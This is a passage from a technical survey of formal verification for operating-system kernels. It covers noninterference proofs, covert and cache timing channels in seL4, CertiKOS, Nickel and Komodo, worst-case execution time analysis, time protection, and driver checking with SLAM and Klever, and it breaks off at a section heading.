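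Take the four-page machine, whose code always hands out the lowest free page, and a policy that allows no flow between A and B. Suppose B allocates a page, A allocates two, and B allocates another:

```
full run:     B.alloc → 0    A.alloc → 1    A.alloc → 2    B.alloc → 3
purged run:   B.alloc → 0                                  B.alloc → 1
```

B's second call returns 3 in one run and 1 in the other, so the code violates noninterference. In the run that returns 3, B can compute 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, the number of pages A took in between. If A is malicious, it can send B a message by choosing how many pages to take. An unintended route for information like this is called a covert channel.

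### Unwinding conditions

The definition covers sequences of any length, so nobody can check it run by run. Unwinding conditions reduce it to single calls. For each domain u, whoever does the proof defines a relation s ~u t, meaning that states s and t look the same to u. It must be an equivalence relation. Write step(s, a) for the state after call a. The conditions are:

```
output consistency:  if s ~dom(a) t, then output(s, a) = output(t, a)
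step consistency:    if s ~u t, then step(s, a) ~u step(t, a)
local respect:       if dom(a) may not send to u, then s ~u step(s, a)
```

Induction over the full sequence of calls, run side by side with the purged one, shows why these conditions suffice. If both sequences contain the next call, step consistency keeps the two states looking the same to u. If the purged sequence omits it, local respect ensures that the call changes nothing u can see. The final states therefore look the same to u, so by output consistency u's next call returns the same value in both.

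The four-page code fails these conditions however we choose B's view. Suppose B's view is the set of pages it holds. Then two states look the same to B if it holds page 0 in both, even if A holds pages 1 and 2 in the first and the other pages are all free in the second. But B's next call returns 3 in the first state and 1 in the second, which violates output consistency. Adding the set of free pages to B's view fixes that, but then A's calls change B's view, which violates local respect.

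If A and B now have separate pools (pages 0 and 1 for A, pages 2 and 3 for B) and B's view is the state of its own pool, all three conditions hold. B's results depend only on that pool, and A's calls never access it.

Some policies let information flow only through an intermediary. In Rushby's example of an encryption controller, messages may pass from the plaintext side to the network side only through the encryption device or through a bypass for headers. The purge function above would delete every call by the plaintext side, although the policy allows those calls to affect the network side through the encryption device. The revised definition keeps a call if later calls by permitted intermediaries could pass on its effect. Step consistency then needs to hold only when s and t also look the same to the caller.

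### How refinement loses confidentiality

The page specification lets alloc return any free page. We use the corrected version, which permits an error only when no page is free. Suppose B holds page 0 and then receives page 3. Under the specification alone, A might hold neither, one or both of pages 1 and 2. If B receives page 1 instead, A might hold neither, one or both of pages 2 and 3. The specification is not perfectly confidential, since B learns that A does not hold the page B was given, but it leaves open whether A holds zero, one or two pages.

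The code takes the lowest free page, so page 3 means A holds two pages and page 1 means it holds none. The specification allows every run of the code, so the refinement proof succeeds even though the code reveals how many pages A holds.

A scheduler that is free to pick any thread can leak a secret bit through its choice in the same way.

The seL4 and CertiKOS security proofs avoid the problem by forbidding the specification to leave open any choice that a user program can see. This rule follows from step consistency when s and t are the same state, because all the states that one call can lead to must then look the same to every observer. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, report that their proof exposed several places where the kernel made a visible choice using data that the abstract specification left out,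 and they added that detail to the specification.

A deterministic specification does not close the leak, though. If we specify that alloc returns the lowest free page, the noninterference proof fails, and someone has to change the interface. Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, in *Nickel*, and Costanzo, Shao and Gu, in *End-to-End Verification of Information-Flow Security for C and Assembly Programs*, describe several ways to do this:

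- **Divide the names.** Separate page pools are one example. Costanzo and colleagues did the same for process numbers. If each process may have at most m children, the next child of process i, which already has c children, gets the number i × m + c + 1. With m = 3, the children of process 1 are 4, 5 and 6, and those of process 2 are 7, 8 and 9.
- **Hide the names.** If programs see only virtual addresses, the choice of physical page reveals nothing. But A could still take every page and make B's request fail, so each process also needs a quota. Costanzo and colleagues proved that the unused quotas never add up to more than the number of free pages. A request within quota therefore always succeeds.
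- **Let the caller choose.** The program asks for a particular page, as in Hyperkernel. An error for an occupied page would still reveal that another program has it, so the kernel must check the caller's authority before it returns a specific error.
- **Encrypt the names.** Unpredictable 64-bit identifiers leak very little in practice. They still violate the definition, though, and a proof would have to reason about probabilities. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues avoided them for that reason.

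### Confidentiality in seL4

The seL4 proof assumes that all user programs are malicious and cooperate with each other. The attacker knows the kernel's code and the configuration of the whole system, and doesn't know only the contents of other partitions. A partition is a group of programs together with the kernel objects they use.

The theorem is a variant of noninterference called nonleakage, which von Oheimb, in *Information Flow Control Revisited*, introduced. It compares two starting states instead of deleting calls:

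```
if    s and t look the same to partition p, to the scheduler, and to
      every partition that may send information to p in the next n steps
then  the states reached from s and t after n steps look the same to p
```

Nonleakage hides the contents of other partitions but not the fact that they ran. This suits seL4, where partitions take turns on a fixed, public schedule. Within its turn, a partition schedules its threads by priority.

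The theorem holds only for suitable configurations. seL4's documentation adds that confidentiality holds between the scheduler's domains, not between arbitrary threads. Murray and colleagues required the following when they first proved it:

- Only the timer interrupt is on, so drivers have to poll their devices. The kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's.
- Devices do not use DMA.
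- The kernel holds a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, in a place no program can reach. seL4 deletes an object along with its last capability, so without the spare, a partition that deleted its own capability could find out whether another partition still had one.

The problem with deletion surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. However, the only changes to the C code were the new partition scheduler and one minor simplification.

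Developers compiled the fixed schedule into the kernel and could not change it while the system ran, although a virtual machine might need long turns while it boots and short ones afterwards. In June 2026, Proofcraft announced a verified replacement, available in seL4 15.0.0, that lets a system load semi-static schedules at run time and use different ones in different phases. Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm that August, after the proofs of functional correctness in 2024 and integrity in 2025.

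### Covert channels in CertiKOS and Nickel

Costanzo and colleagues worked with mCertiKOS, a simpler CertiKOS kernel than mC2, and turned off explicit communication between processes. Their proof took 6,285 lines of Coq and exposed several leaks. For example, the kernel gave each new process the lowest unused number, so a program could count the processes that others had created between two of its own calls. The kernel also didn't clear the register that holds the address of the last page fault when it switched processes. They fixed this by adding one line of assembly to clear it.

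One proof step failed because a physical page could have two virtual addresses. In one state, virtual addresses v and w map to the same physical page, and in another they map to two pages with identical contents. The two states look the same to the program until it writes to v, which changes the value at w only in the first state. The proof therefore needed an invariant that the kernel never maps a page twice.

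Nickel automates this kind of proof. Developers write the policy, the interface specification, the views and the invariants, and Z3 checks the unwinding and refinement conditions. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues applied Nickel to three systems:

- **NiKOS**, a small kernel modelled on mCertiKOS. The mCertiKOS specification said that loading a program used no memory, but the code allocated pages and charged them to a quota. NiKOS loads each page on first use instead, which makes the two agree.
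- **ARINC 653**, an avionics standard for keeping applications apart. Nickel reproduced three known channels, caused by missing permission checks, shared identifiers and revealing error codes.
- **NiStar**, a new kernel in which every object has secrecy and integrity labels. A spellchecker may read Alice's secret files, for example, but can then send its results only to a program she trusts to display them. NiStar is based on HiStar, an earlier kernel in which a thread could sometimes delete an object that it had no right to modify. Anyone who could read the object would see it vanish, which could convey one bit. NiStar requires permission to write to the object first.

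When NiStar's scheduler was replaced with an ordinary round-robin one to test the method, Nickel reported a violation. In an experiment, a background process repeatedly created and killed 30 children. The gaps between another process's turns changed under round-robin scheduling but stayed constant under NiStar's scheduler.

Specifying and verifying NiStar with Nickel took one person six weeks, and Z3 takes 72 minutes to check the proof. The hardest step was deciding which parts of the state each domain could observe. Nickel works only for deterministic interfaces on one core.

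### When the operating system is the attacker

An enclave is a program that runs in protected memory that even the operating system cannot read. Intel's SGX implements enclaves in hardware, while Komodo implements them with a monitor, a small privileged program written in verified Arm assembly. *Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the attacker controls the operating system and proves noninterference in both directions, so the attacker can neither learn an enclave's secrets nor influence what it computes, except through the channels that the interface provides.

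In Komodo, the operating system still manages memory and picks each enclave's pages, but the monitor checks every request. In SGX, the operating system can cause page faults in an enclave and deduce secrets from them. Komodo's operating system cannot cause such faults, and if the enclave itself triggers an exception, the operating system learns only the type of exception. The monitor and enclaves are restricted to one core. According to Microsoft's *Project Komodo* page, the project is no longer maintained.

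SeKVM extends such guarantees to KVM, the Linux hypervisor, which runs whole operating systems as virtual machines. Its developers separated a small core from the rest of KVM, so that guarantees proved about the core protect the virtual machines even if the rest is compromised. According to the abstract archived on CPS-VO, a research portal, they proved noninterference for the top-level specification in Coq and showed that it also holds for the implementation. This was the first machine-checked security proof for a commodity multiprocessor hypervisor.

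Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture builds a similar division of labour into the platform. The hypervisor allocates memory to protected virtual machines, called realms, but firmware checks what the hypervisor does with that memory. In 2022, researchers at Columbia University and Arm published a Coq proof of the correctness and security of an early version of this firmware.

The policies differ in what they permit and in what they let the attacker see:

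| System | Permitted flows | Attacker controls | Attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | between partitions where capabilities allow it; from the scheduler to everyone | all user programs | its own memory and registers, results of calls, timer ticks |
| mCertiKOS | none between processes | other processes | its own registers, virtual memory, quota and number of children |
| NiStar | wherever labels allow, including declassification by an owner | untrusted threads | results of calls, objects it may read, its own turns on the processor |
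| Komodo | from an enclave to the operating system: exit value, exception type, shared pages | the operating system and other enclaves | everything outside protected memory |

None of the proofs in the table rules out leaks through running time or shared caches. Each proof also does not cover anything else that its model omits. The mCertiKOS model, for instance, has no instruction for reading the processor's time-stamp counter, so its theorem does not cover programs that read the counter.

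### Isolation as a test for submitted kernels

Isolation properties could suit a grader because they are short and do not depend on a kernel's internals. The three Nickel policies take between 14 and 33 lines, while NiStar's interface specification takes 714. As Rushby points out, a noninterference policy does not prescribe a mechanism, so kernels with very different designs can satisfy the same policy. The person who submits the kernel can write the views and invariants, because bad ones only make the proof fail.

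The grader must fix the policy, the assignment of calls to domains, and the list of outputs. Otherwise someone could submit a policy that permits every flow, which any kernel satisfies, or leave a leaking value off the list.

Even with all of that fixed, a useless kernel can pass. If every call returns −1 and changes nothing, all outputs are equal and no state ever changes, so the unwinding conditions and integrity hold for every policy. Suppose the grader also requires alloc to succeed whenever the caller's pool has a free page. A kernel that gives B page 2 on every call still passes, although two successful calls give B only one page. To reject that kernel, the grader must also require that the returned page was free before the call and belongs to the caller afterwards. Together, these requirements make up most of the functional specification of alloc.

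## Timing: worst-case execution time and time protection

Each rule of a functional specification gives a return value and a next state but not the time taken, so an allocator that counts to a billion before it returns a page satisfies the same specification as a fast one. Processor models have the same gap because, as Heiser points out, instruction sets deliberately leave timing unspecified.

Some systems need an upper bound on execution time. A flight controller, for example, must react to a sensor before a deadline. Others need execution time not to depend on secrets. A kernel call that takes 1,000 cycles when a secret bit is 0 and 2,000 when it is 1 meets a limit of 3,000 cycles but leaks the bit to anyone who can time it.

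### Computing a worst-case bound

Worst-case execution time (WCET) is an upper bound, valid for every input and state, on how long a piece of code can run. Measurement can't establish one, because the slowest case may never occur in a test. Blackham, Shi and colleagues (2011), in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel*, mention measured limits for the real-time system RTLinux that later turned out to be wrong. They used static analysis, which works on the compiled binary:

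1. Divide the binary into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle. The control-flow graph has an edge wherever one block can follow another.
2. Use a model of the pipeline and caches to bound the cycles that each block takes. If the analysis can't tell whether some data is in the cache, it must allow for a slow read from memory.
3. Find a loop bound, the maximum number of iterations, for every loop.
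4. Exclude infeasible paths, which are routes through the graph that no real run can take because their branch conditions contradict one another.
5. Find the largest total time that satisfies all these constraints.

Suppose a kernel routine processes a message of n words, where n is between 1 and 16. The first word is a header, which takes longer to process, and the word index i starts at 0.

```
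do {
    if (i == 0)                  // block A:   5 cycles
        process the header       // block B: 400 cycles
    else
        copy word i              // block C: 110 cycles
    i++;
} while (i < n);
```

The compiler puts a copy of the last two lines at the end of both B and C, so there are three blocks. Let a, b and c be the number of times each one runs. The bound is the solution of an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns and linear constraints:

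```
maximise     5a + 400b + 110c
subject to   a = b + c      each run of A leads to B or C
             a ≤ 16         loop bound
             b ≤ 1          B runs only when i = 0
```

With all three constraints, the answer is 80 + 400 + 15 × 110 = 2,130 cycles. Without the last line, the solver counts the header code 16 times and returns 16 × 405 = 6,480 cycles. Without the loop bound, there is no maximum. The solver works with counts, so it doesn't have to list the more than 100,000 routes through this small graph.

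### Computed and measured times for seL4

Blackham and colleagues analysed seL4's worst-case execution time on an 800 MHz Arm Cortex-A8 processor. Some of the restrictions that made the kernel easier to verify also helped this analysis. For example, the C code has no function pointers, so a tool could work out where every jump leads. The binary has only 2,384 basic blocks, but a block's execution time depends on what ran before it, so the analysis used a separate copy of a function for each call to it. This produced about 400,000 blocks and an integer program with 2.3 million variables, which took about four hours to solve.

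The processor's caches replace their contents at random, so the analysis had to treat each 32 KiB cache as a simpler 8 KiB one. Blackham and colleagues also switched off the second-level cache and branch prediction, which their model left out. The analysis first gave a worst case of over 20 milliseconds, for a path that could not occur. They excluded infeasible paths by hand until the worst remaining path was possible. They then wrote tests that followed the worst paths and timed the tests on the chip.

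| Entry to the kernel | Computed bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Any system call | 1,634.8 µs | 305.2 µs |
| Messaging and scheduling calls only | 387.4 µs | 46.4 µs |
| Page fault | 175.5 µs | 18.9 µs |
| Interrupt | 104.7 µs | 13.1 µs |

If the model is sound, the true worst case lies between the two columns, because a test may not put the caches in their worst state. An interrupt may have to wait for the longest kernel path and then for its own delivery, so the guaranteed response time is 1.74 milliseconds, or 0.49 milliseconds if programs make only messaging and scheduling calls.

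This analysis had two weak points. People had entered the bounds of all 56 loops by hand, and the kernel contained extra, as yet unverified preemption points, where it checks for waiting interrupts.

### Loop bounds from the correctness proof

In *High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS*, Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017) replaced the manual steps with proofs about the verified kernel. They reused the toolchain that checks seL4's binary against its C code. For a loop that adds 4 to a register until it reaches 256, the tool proves by induction that the register holds 4 times the number of completed iterations and stays below 256 inside the loop. The loop therefore runs at most 64 times.

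The tool found bounds for all 69 loops that needed one, but only 48 of them using the binary alone. Many of the others depend on facts from the functional proof. For example, seL4 looks up a capability by walking through a tree of tables, and nothing in the loop's code limits the depth of the tree. But the functional proof includes an invariant that every table resolves at least one bit of the 32-bit address, so the loop runs at most 32 times. Sewell and colleagues added 23 assertions to the C source to pass such facts to the tool, and proved each one in Isabelle. Seven of them exclude an impossible path in which deleting a reply capability starts a long cleanup. Blackham and colleagues had removed this path by hand.

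An SMT solver removed other infeasible paths. The tool took the worst path from the integer program and used the solver to check whether all its branch conditions could hold at once. If not, it added a constraint and solved the program again. For a system that never creates or deletes kernel objects while running, this reduced the bound from 1,193,000 to 532,000 cycles, or one millisecond on the 532 MHz chip. With all system calls allowed and objects limited to 64 KiB, the bound was 6.3 million cycles, about 12 milliseconds. That figure also assumes preemption points in three slow operations that did not yet have them. Sewell and colleagues reported no measured times for comparison.

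Improving a bound can require changes to the kernel and its proof. Creating a large object took a long time because the kernel had to fill its memory with zeros. Letting interrupts stop this work added 62 lines of C and removed 56, but the proof changes totalled about 20,000 lines and took an experienced engineer nine weeks.

### Why the analysis lapsed

The method needs a worst-case time for every instruction. Trustworthy Systems' *WCET* page explains that Arm stopped publishing these when it moved to out-of-order processors, which rearrange instructions as they run. The analysis was therefore limited to older cores. Meanwhile, the kernel changed and the analysis tool was no longer maintained. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit et al., 2026) concludes that seL4 lost its hard real-time guarantees. Arm later resumed publishing latencies for its in-order cores.

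Sillitoe and colleagues have adapted another tool, Heptane, to analyse the whole 64-bit RISC-V kernel in its mixed-criticality configuration. The July paper shows that the analysis does not yet give a usable bound, although Heiser's March 2026 article describes it as re-established. The paper's figure of 21 million cycles is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it assumes that every loop runs ten times and uses invented instruction times.

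The team is getting real instruction times from CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core. They measure each execution unit in simulation to find a candidate limit, then use a model checker to prove it from the chip's design. They expect to finish in early 2027. Some loops will still have no fixed bound, because they walk through queues whose length depends on the number of tasks in the system. These loops need either a formula with the queue length as a parameter or more preemption points.

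### How shared hardware leaks information

A bound on execution time does not prevent leaks through caches. Suppose programs A and B take turns on one core, and B fills the cache by reading a large buffer. After A runs, B reads the buffer again and times each access. B learns from the slow reads which parts of the cache A used. A can signal to B this way on purpose, or leak a secret by accident. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an attack on the encryption program GnuPG in which the gaps between cache accesses revealed the bits of a secret key.

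The TLB leaks in the same way, since A's page translations push out B's. Branch predictors use the outcomes of earlier jumps to predict later ones, so A's jumps can change the speed of B's. These are called microarchitectural timing channels because they use hardware state that the instruction set hides. seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover them.

Ge and colleagues propose time protection, a set of kernel mechanisms that prevent security domains, the groups of programs being kept apart, from sharing such state:

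- When the processor switches domains, the kernel flushes all state inside the core, including the first-level caches, the TLB and the branch predictors.
- The kernel divides larger caches by colour. A page's physical address determines which part of the cache can hold it, and pages that compete for the same part have the same colour. Giving the domains pages of different colours keeps them apart.
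- Each domain gets its own copy of the kernel's code, stack and almost all its global data.
- The kernel pads every switch to a fixed length. Flushing takes longer if the previous domain has modified a lot of cached data, so its duration could otherwise carry a message.
- Only the current domain's interrupts are on, apart from the timer that ends its turn. Otherwise A could set a device to interrupt B's turn.

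The number of colours is the cache size divided by (ways × page size), where "ways" is the number of places where the cache can store a given piece of memory. A 1 MiB cache with 16 ways and 4 KiB pages has 16 colours. A 32 KiB first-level cache with 8 ways has only one, so the kernel has to flush it.

Colouring user memory alone does not stop leaks through the cache when the domains share a kernel. On an x86 machine, one program made different system calls, and another counted misses on the cache lines the kernel uses to handle those calls. This channel carried 395 bits per second. Giving each domain its own copy of the kernel reduced that to almost nothing.

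### Measured leakage and cost

Ge and colleagues measured, in thousandths of a bit, how much a receiver learns from each symbol sent. Sampling noise makes even a closed channel appear to leak slightly, so they also calculated the largest value consistent with no leak.

| Channel | Unprotected | With time protection | Consistent with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | up to 0.6 |
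| x86, TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 | up to 23.9 |
| x86, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | up to 3.7 |
| Arm, first-level data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | up to 39.7 |
| Arm, length of the cache flush | 1,400 | 16.3 | up to 24.6 |

The second-level cache on x86 still leaked information. Ge and colleagues attribute this leak to the prefetcher, which loads data a program is likely to need, because disabling it reduced the leak to 6.4.

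Time protection added fairly little overhead. A domain switch took about 30 microseconds, compared with 271 on x86 and 414 on Arm for flushing every cache. Time slices typically last 10 milliseconds or more. Most benchmark programs slowed by less than 2% when they had half the cache. Sending messages between programs became 13–15% slower on Arm but hardly slower on x86.

### A new contract with the hardware

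Ge and colleagues found that x86 had no instruction for flushing only the first-level caches, so their kernel read through a large buffer to push out the old contents. This works only if the cache's undocumented replacement policy matches their assumption. x86 and Arm processors also contain hidden state that no instruction can reset. Time protection therefore needs a stronger contract than today's instruction sets provide, one that lets software either partition or reset all shared state that affects timing.

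*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) proposes a RISC-V instruction, `fence.t`, that clears the core's hidden state and makes the time of a domain switch independent of what ran before. Of three versions built on the CVA6 core, the most effective erased all state in the core that the instruction set does not define. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023), this version needed 0.4% more silicon, took no longer than flushing the first-level data cache, and closed every known channel on that core.

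### Time protection as a theorem

A proof can't follow the exact sequence of memory accesses, since processors reorder them and cache designs are secret. Buckley and colleagues instead keep a set of touched addresses, which contains every address the kernel might access and possibly others. They also add flushable state (such as first-level caches), partitionable state (such as coloured caches) and a clock to the machine state.

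The running domain can observe all the flushable state, its own part of the partitionable state, and the exact time. The model lets the hardware perform any sequence of accesses within the touched set, but the choice may depend only on state that the running domain can observe. Leaving aside a little shared kernel data, the theorem is roughly:

```
if    every kernel step touches only the running domain's partition,
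      every domain switch flushes the core and pads the time, and
      confidentiality holds when the touched set counts as visible
then  confidentiality holds with the caches and the clock included
```

When the processor switches from A to B, the flush erases any of A's secrets held in the core's own state, B cannot observe any held in A's part of the larger cache, and the padding hides any effect they had on how long the switch took. This argument needs no model of how caches work internally. Unlike ordinary confidentiality, the property should also survive refinement, because the proof already allows every order of accesses within the touched set and the code may not touch anything outside that set.

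The proof work exposed a flaw in the 2018 design, which loaded shared kernel data into the cache during each domain switch to put the cache in a known state. Buckley and colleagues concluded that ordinary reads cannot guarantee this unless the replacement policy is known. They expect to avoid the problem by reducing the shared data to the domain schedule, which the kernel always reads in the same order.

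They proved the theorem in Isabelle in 2023, but had not yet shown that seL4 meets its conditions. In July 2026, *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reported that seL4's abstract specification was connected to the theorem except for the invariant on touched addresses, whose proof was still in progress. The next step is to extend the result to the C code. This work covers only domains that never communicate.

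One-way communication is harder to protect. If B may send data to A through a shared page, B can time its own accesses to learn whether A has read the data, so information leaks from A to B. Preventing this without slow copying or reserved colours requires an instruction that flushes selected parts of the larger cache. Sison's group is now using a RISC-V platform whose cache supports this.

### Timing requirements for a grader

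A grader can already require proofs that system calls terminate and that loops stay within fixed bounds. It must check these proofs, because a submitter who understates a loop bound gets a lower estimate of worst-case execution time. Converting the bounds to microseconds requires reliable instruction times, and the result holds only for one binary on one chip. A grader could still rank submissions using an invented table of instruction times, like the one Sillitoe and colleagues used, but the ranking would not show that any submission meets a deadline.

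A grader can use measurements to reject a kernel that leaks but not to accept one, since a kernel may leak through a channel that the tests don't probe. The grader could instead require a proof that each kernel step touches only the running domain's memory and that every domain switch flushes and pads in the right order. No one has finished such a proof for seL4, and the result would hold only on hardware that satisfies the new contract. The grader would also have to limit the padding, or a kernel that takes a full second to switch domains would pass. But a kernel leaks if its padded switch time is shorter than the slowest possible switch, so the grader also needs a sound WCET bound for the switch.

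## Device drivers: rules of the kernel interface and models of the device

A device driver works between the kernel and a piece of hardware, and it can break the rules of either. It may release a lock it doesn't hold, which can leave kernel data unprotected, or write a byte to a serial port whose queue is full, which loses the byte. The lock rule applies to every driver, so one statement of it is enough to check thousands of drivers for violations. Checking how a driver uses a serial port requires a model of that port, including the parts of its state that no program can read.

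### A lock rule and a ten-line driver

SLAM, which Microsoft researchers began around 2000, checks whether a C program follows the rules of the functions it calls. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* describes how it works. Programmers write each rule in a small C-like language, as a state machine that moves when the program calls certain functions. The rule for locks is:

```
state:    Unlocked or Locked, at first Unlocked
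acquire:  Unlocked → Locked       Locked → error
release:  Locked → Unlocked       Unlocked → error
```

The following driver function obeys the rule, because lines 4 and 8 run under the same condition:

```
 1  void send(int n) {
 2      init(&lock);
 3      if (n > 0)
 4          acquire(&lock);
 5      status = BUSY;
 6      if (n > 0) {
 7          total = total + n;
 8          release(&lock);
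 9      }
10  }
```

SLAM first combines the driver with the rule by inserting code before each call to acquire or release. This code updates the state, or jumps to an error point if the rule forbids the call. The driver breaks the rule exactly when the combined program can reach the error point.

The combined program has too many states to explore one by one, since n alone can have billions of values. SLAM therefore builds a Boolean program, which has the same branches, loops and calls but only true-or-false variables. Each variable stands for a predicate, meaning a condition on the original program's state. At first the only predicate is "the state is Locked", which comes from the rule. If L is its variable, the Boolean program is:

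```
L = false
if (*)  { if (L)  error;  L = true;  }     // lines 3–4
if (*)  { if (!L) error;  L = false; }     // lines 6–8
```

The star means that either branch is possible, because no variable records anything about n. This technique is called predicate abstraction. Every run of the driver is also a run of the Boolean program, but the Boolean program has extra runs that the driver does not have.

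A model checker then explores all the states of the Boolean program and finds a counterexample, a path that skips the first branch, takes the second, and releases a lock without acquiring it. SLAM checks whether the real driver can follow this path. For that to happen, n > 0 would have to be false on line 3 and true on line 6, but nothing in between changes n. An automatic prover finds that the two conditions contradict each other, so the counterexample is spurious.

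The contradiction depends on the predicate n > 0, so SLAM adds a variable P for it and builds a new Boolean program:

```
L = false;  P = *
if (P)  { if (L)  error;  L = true;  }
if (P)  { if (!L) error;  L = false; }
```

The program acquires the lock and then releases it if P is true, and does neither if P is false. The error is therefore unreachable in the Boolean program, and so also in the driver.

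Now suppose that line 5 reads a new value of n from the device. P can then change between the two tests, and the model checker again finds the path that skips the acquire. This time the path is possible, for example if n is 0 at first and 5 afterwards, so SLAM reports it as a bug.

SLAM's loop of abstracting a program, finding a counterexample and adding predicates may never end, because some programs need infinitely many predicates. In practice, SLAM reached a definite result in over 96% of its checks on large classes of drivers.

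### Static Driver Verifier and Linux Driver Verification

A driver has no main function; the kernel calls its functions when, for example, a program opens the device or an interrupt arrives. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier (SDV) therefore supplied a harness that called the driver's functions in every order that mattered for a rule. It also used stubs in place of the kernel functions that the driver called. A stub for memory allocation, for instance, might return either an address or an error. Driver developers only had to supply the script that built their driver.

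The first version of Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier (SDV) found about one real bug per driver in 30 sample drivers. Microsoft had already tested these samples well, and other companies often copied code from them. SDV 2.0, released with Windows 7 in 2009, had more than 210 rules. Formal verification experts wrote 60 of them, and software engineers and interns wrote or revised the rest. Microsoft ran SDV after all its other tools and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers.

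In drivers built on the older Windows Driver Model, 90% of the reported defects were real, compared with 98% in drivers built on the newer Windows Driver Framework. Microsoft wrote the rules for the newer framework while it was still designing its interface. If a rule was awkward to express, the designers tried to change the interface.

The checks were also fairly quick. In one test, SDV checked 100 drivers, with 450,000 lines of code in total, against 80 rules. The 8,000 driver-rule combinations took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine. Over 97% of them ended in either a proof or a bug report within the 20-minute limit.

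Microsoft nevertheless no longer supports SDV, and the driver kit for Windows 24H2 does not include it, according to Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts*. Developers can still run it from a release dated October 2023. Its main replacement is CodeQL, which treats code as a database and runs queries over it, according to Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement*. Microsoft's hardware certification programme now requires CodeQL tests, according to *Code Analysis for Drivers*. A query can find code that matches a known kind of mistake, but finding none does not prove that every path through the driver obeys the rule.

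Linux Driver Verification (LDV) is a similar project from the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS). Its tool, Klever, divides the kernel into modules, generates an environment for each one, and passes the result to a software model checker such as CPAchecker. According to ISP RAS's *LDV. A technology for static verification of Linux kernel drivers*, each check of a driver against a rule returns Safe, Unsafe or Unknown. The rules cover misuse of locks, resource leaks, and calls that are wrong in a particular context, such as an interrupt handler.

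LDV has found several hundred bugs in Linux. When researchers used Klever to check memory safety in the drivers of Linux 4.11 and 4.16, they confirmed 78 real bugs and wrote patches for 33 of them. People had to go through the warnings to confirm the bugs. In ISP RAS's web interface, an expert can mark a warning as a bug or a false alarm, and the mark then applies to all similar warnings. In 2021, a student project used Klever to look for race conditions in Linux 5.4 drivers. ISP RAS's undated web pages describe Klever as current.

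### What a pass leaves unchecked

The lock rule would also accept a `send` function that acquires the lock, writes garbage to the device and releases it. Adding rules helps with particular mistakes, but rules about kernel functions don't describe what the device should do.

Even for the rules SDV checks, a pass depends on its stubs for kernel functions. If a kernel function can return an error that its stub never returns, SDV does not check how the driver handles that error. SLAM also treats drivers as sequential programs, so it misses bugs that occur only when two cores are running, and it cannot prove properties that depend on the shape of linked data structures.

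*Configurable toolset for static verification of operating systems kernel modules* contrasts static verification, which can find every bug of a given type, with faster tools that use heuristics and miss some bugs. Static verification has this advantage only for the types of bug it checks, and a driver may send the wrong data without containing any of those bugs.

### A serial port's queue

A serial port sends bytes one at a time over a wire. Software usually writes them faster than the wire can carry them, so the port keeps a queue. A simplified specification of a port with room for 16 bytes looks like this:

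```
hidden state:     q     the bytes waiting in the queue, at most 16
                  wire  all the bytes sent so far
read STATUS:      returns 1 if q has fewer than 16 bytes, otherwise 0
write b to DATA:  if q has fewer than 16 bytes, add b to the end of q
                  otherwise b is lost
at any time:      if q is not empty, the port may move its first byte to wire
```

STATUS and DATA are registers, which the processor reads and writes at special memory addresses, but they don't behave like memory. A program cannot read back what it wrote to DATA, and STATUS can change without any program writing to it. On the receiving side, reading removes a byte from the port's input queue.

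A driver can send a byte b in two lines:

```
while (read STATUS == 0) {}
write b to DATA
```

The proof that it never loses b is short. When STATUS returns 1, the queue has room. Before the driver writes to DATA, the port may send some bytes, but that only makes more room. The argument assumes that nothing else writes to the port in the meantime. If two cores run the same code, it can fail:

```
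                                   bytes in q
core 0 reads STATUS, gets 1            15
core 1 reads STATUS, gets 1            15
core 0 writes 'a' to DATA              16
core 1 writes 'b' to DATA              16      'b' is lost
```

xv6 had this bug. Programs printed to the console through one piece of kernel code, and the kernel printed its own messages through another, `printk`. Each checked the status register before writing, but they did not share a lock. Kaashoek and Zeldovich first proved each piece correct on its own. In each proof, the code had exclusive ownership of the port's queue, and when they tried to combine the proofs, the final theorem could not give the same queue to both. Their fix was a single lock for both paths. The developers of xv6 had avoided locks in `printk` on purpose, so that students could still print debugging messages from a deadlocked kernel.

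For received bytes, xv6 relies on the interrupt controller, the hardware that passes device interrupts to the cores. A core claims an interrupt by reading a register, and no other core can claim that interrupt until the first core reports that it has finished. In the proof, a successful claim gives the core a token that represents the exclusive right to read from the serial port's input queue.

### Interrupt handlers in CertiKOS

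The two-line driver wastes processor time while it waits. Most drivers instead let the kernel do other work until the device sends an interrupt. Interrupts make proofs harder, because the handler may run between almost any two kernel instructions and change data that the driver uses.

Hao Chen, Xiongnan Wu and colleagues added verified, interrupt-driven drivers to CertiKOS in *Toward Compositional Verification of Interruptible OS Kernels and Device Drivers* (2016). They treat a driver, including its interrupt handler, as if it ran on a separate processor that belongs to the device. Other kernel code can reach the driver's data only by calling the driver, so proofs about that code can ignore when the handler runs. The driver and device then form a simpler abstract device for the next layer of the kernel. For example, a serial port and its driver can appear as a list of bytes with operations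 to read and write.

In their xv6 proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich built interrupts into the proof rule for each instruction instead of giving the driver a separate processor. Each rule allows any number of interrupts before the instruction runs. They note that the CertiKOS device models raise interrupts but do not access memory.

### Generating a driver by winning a game

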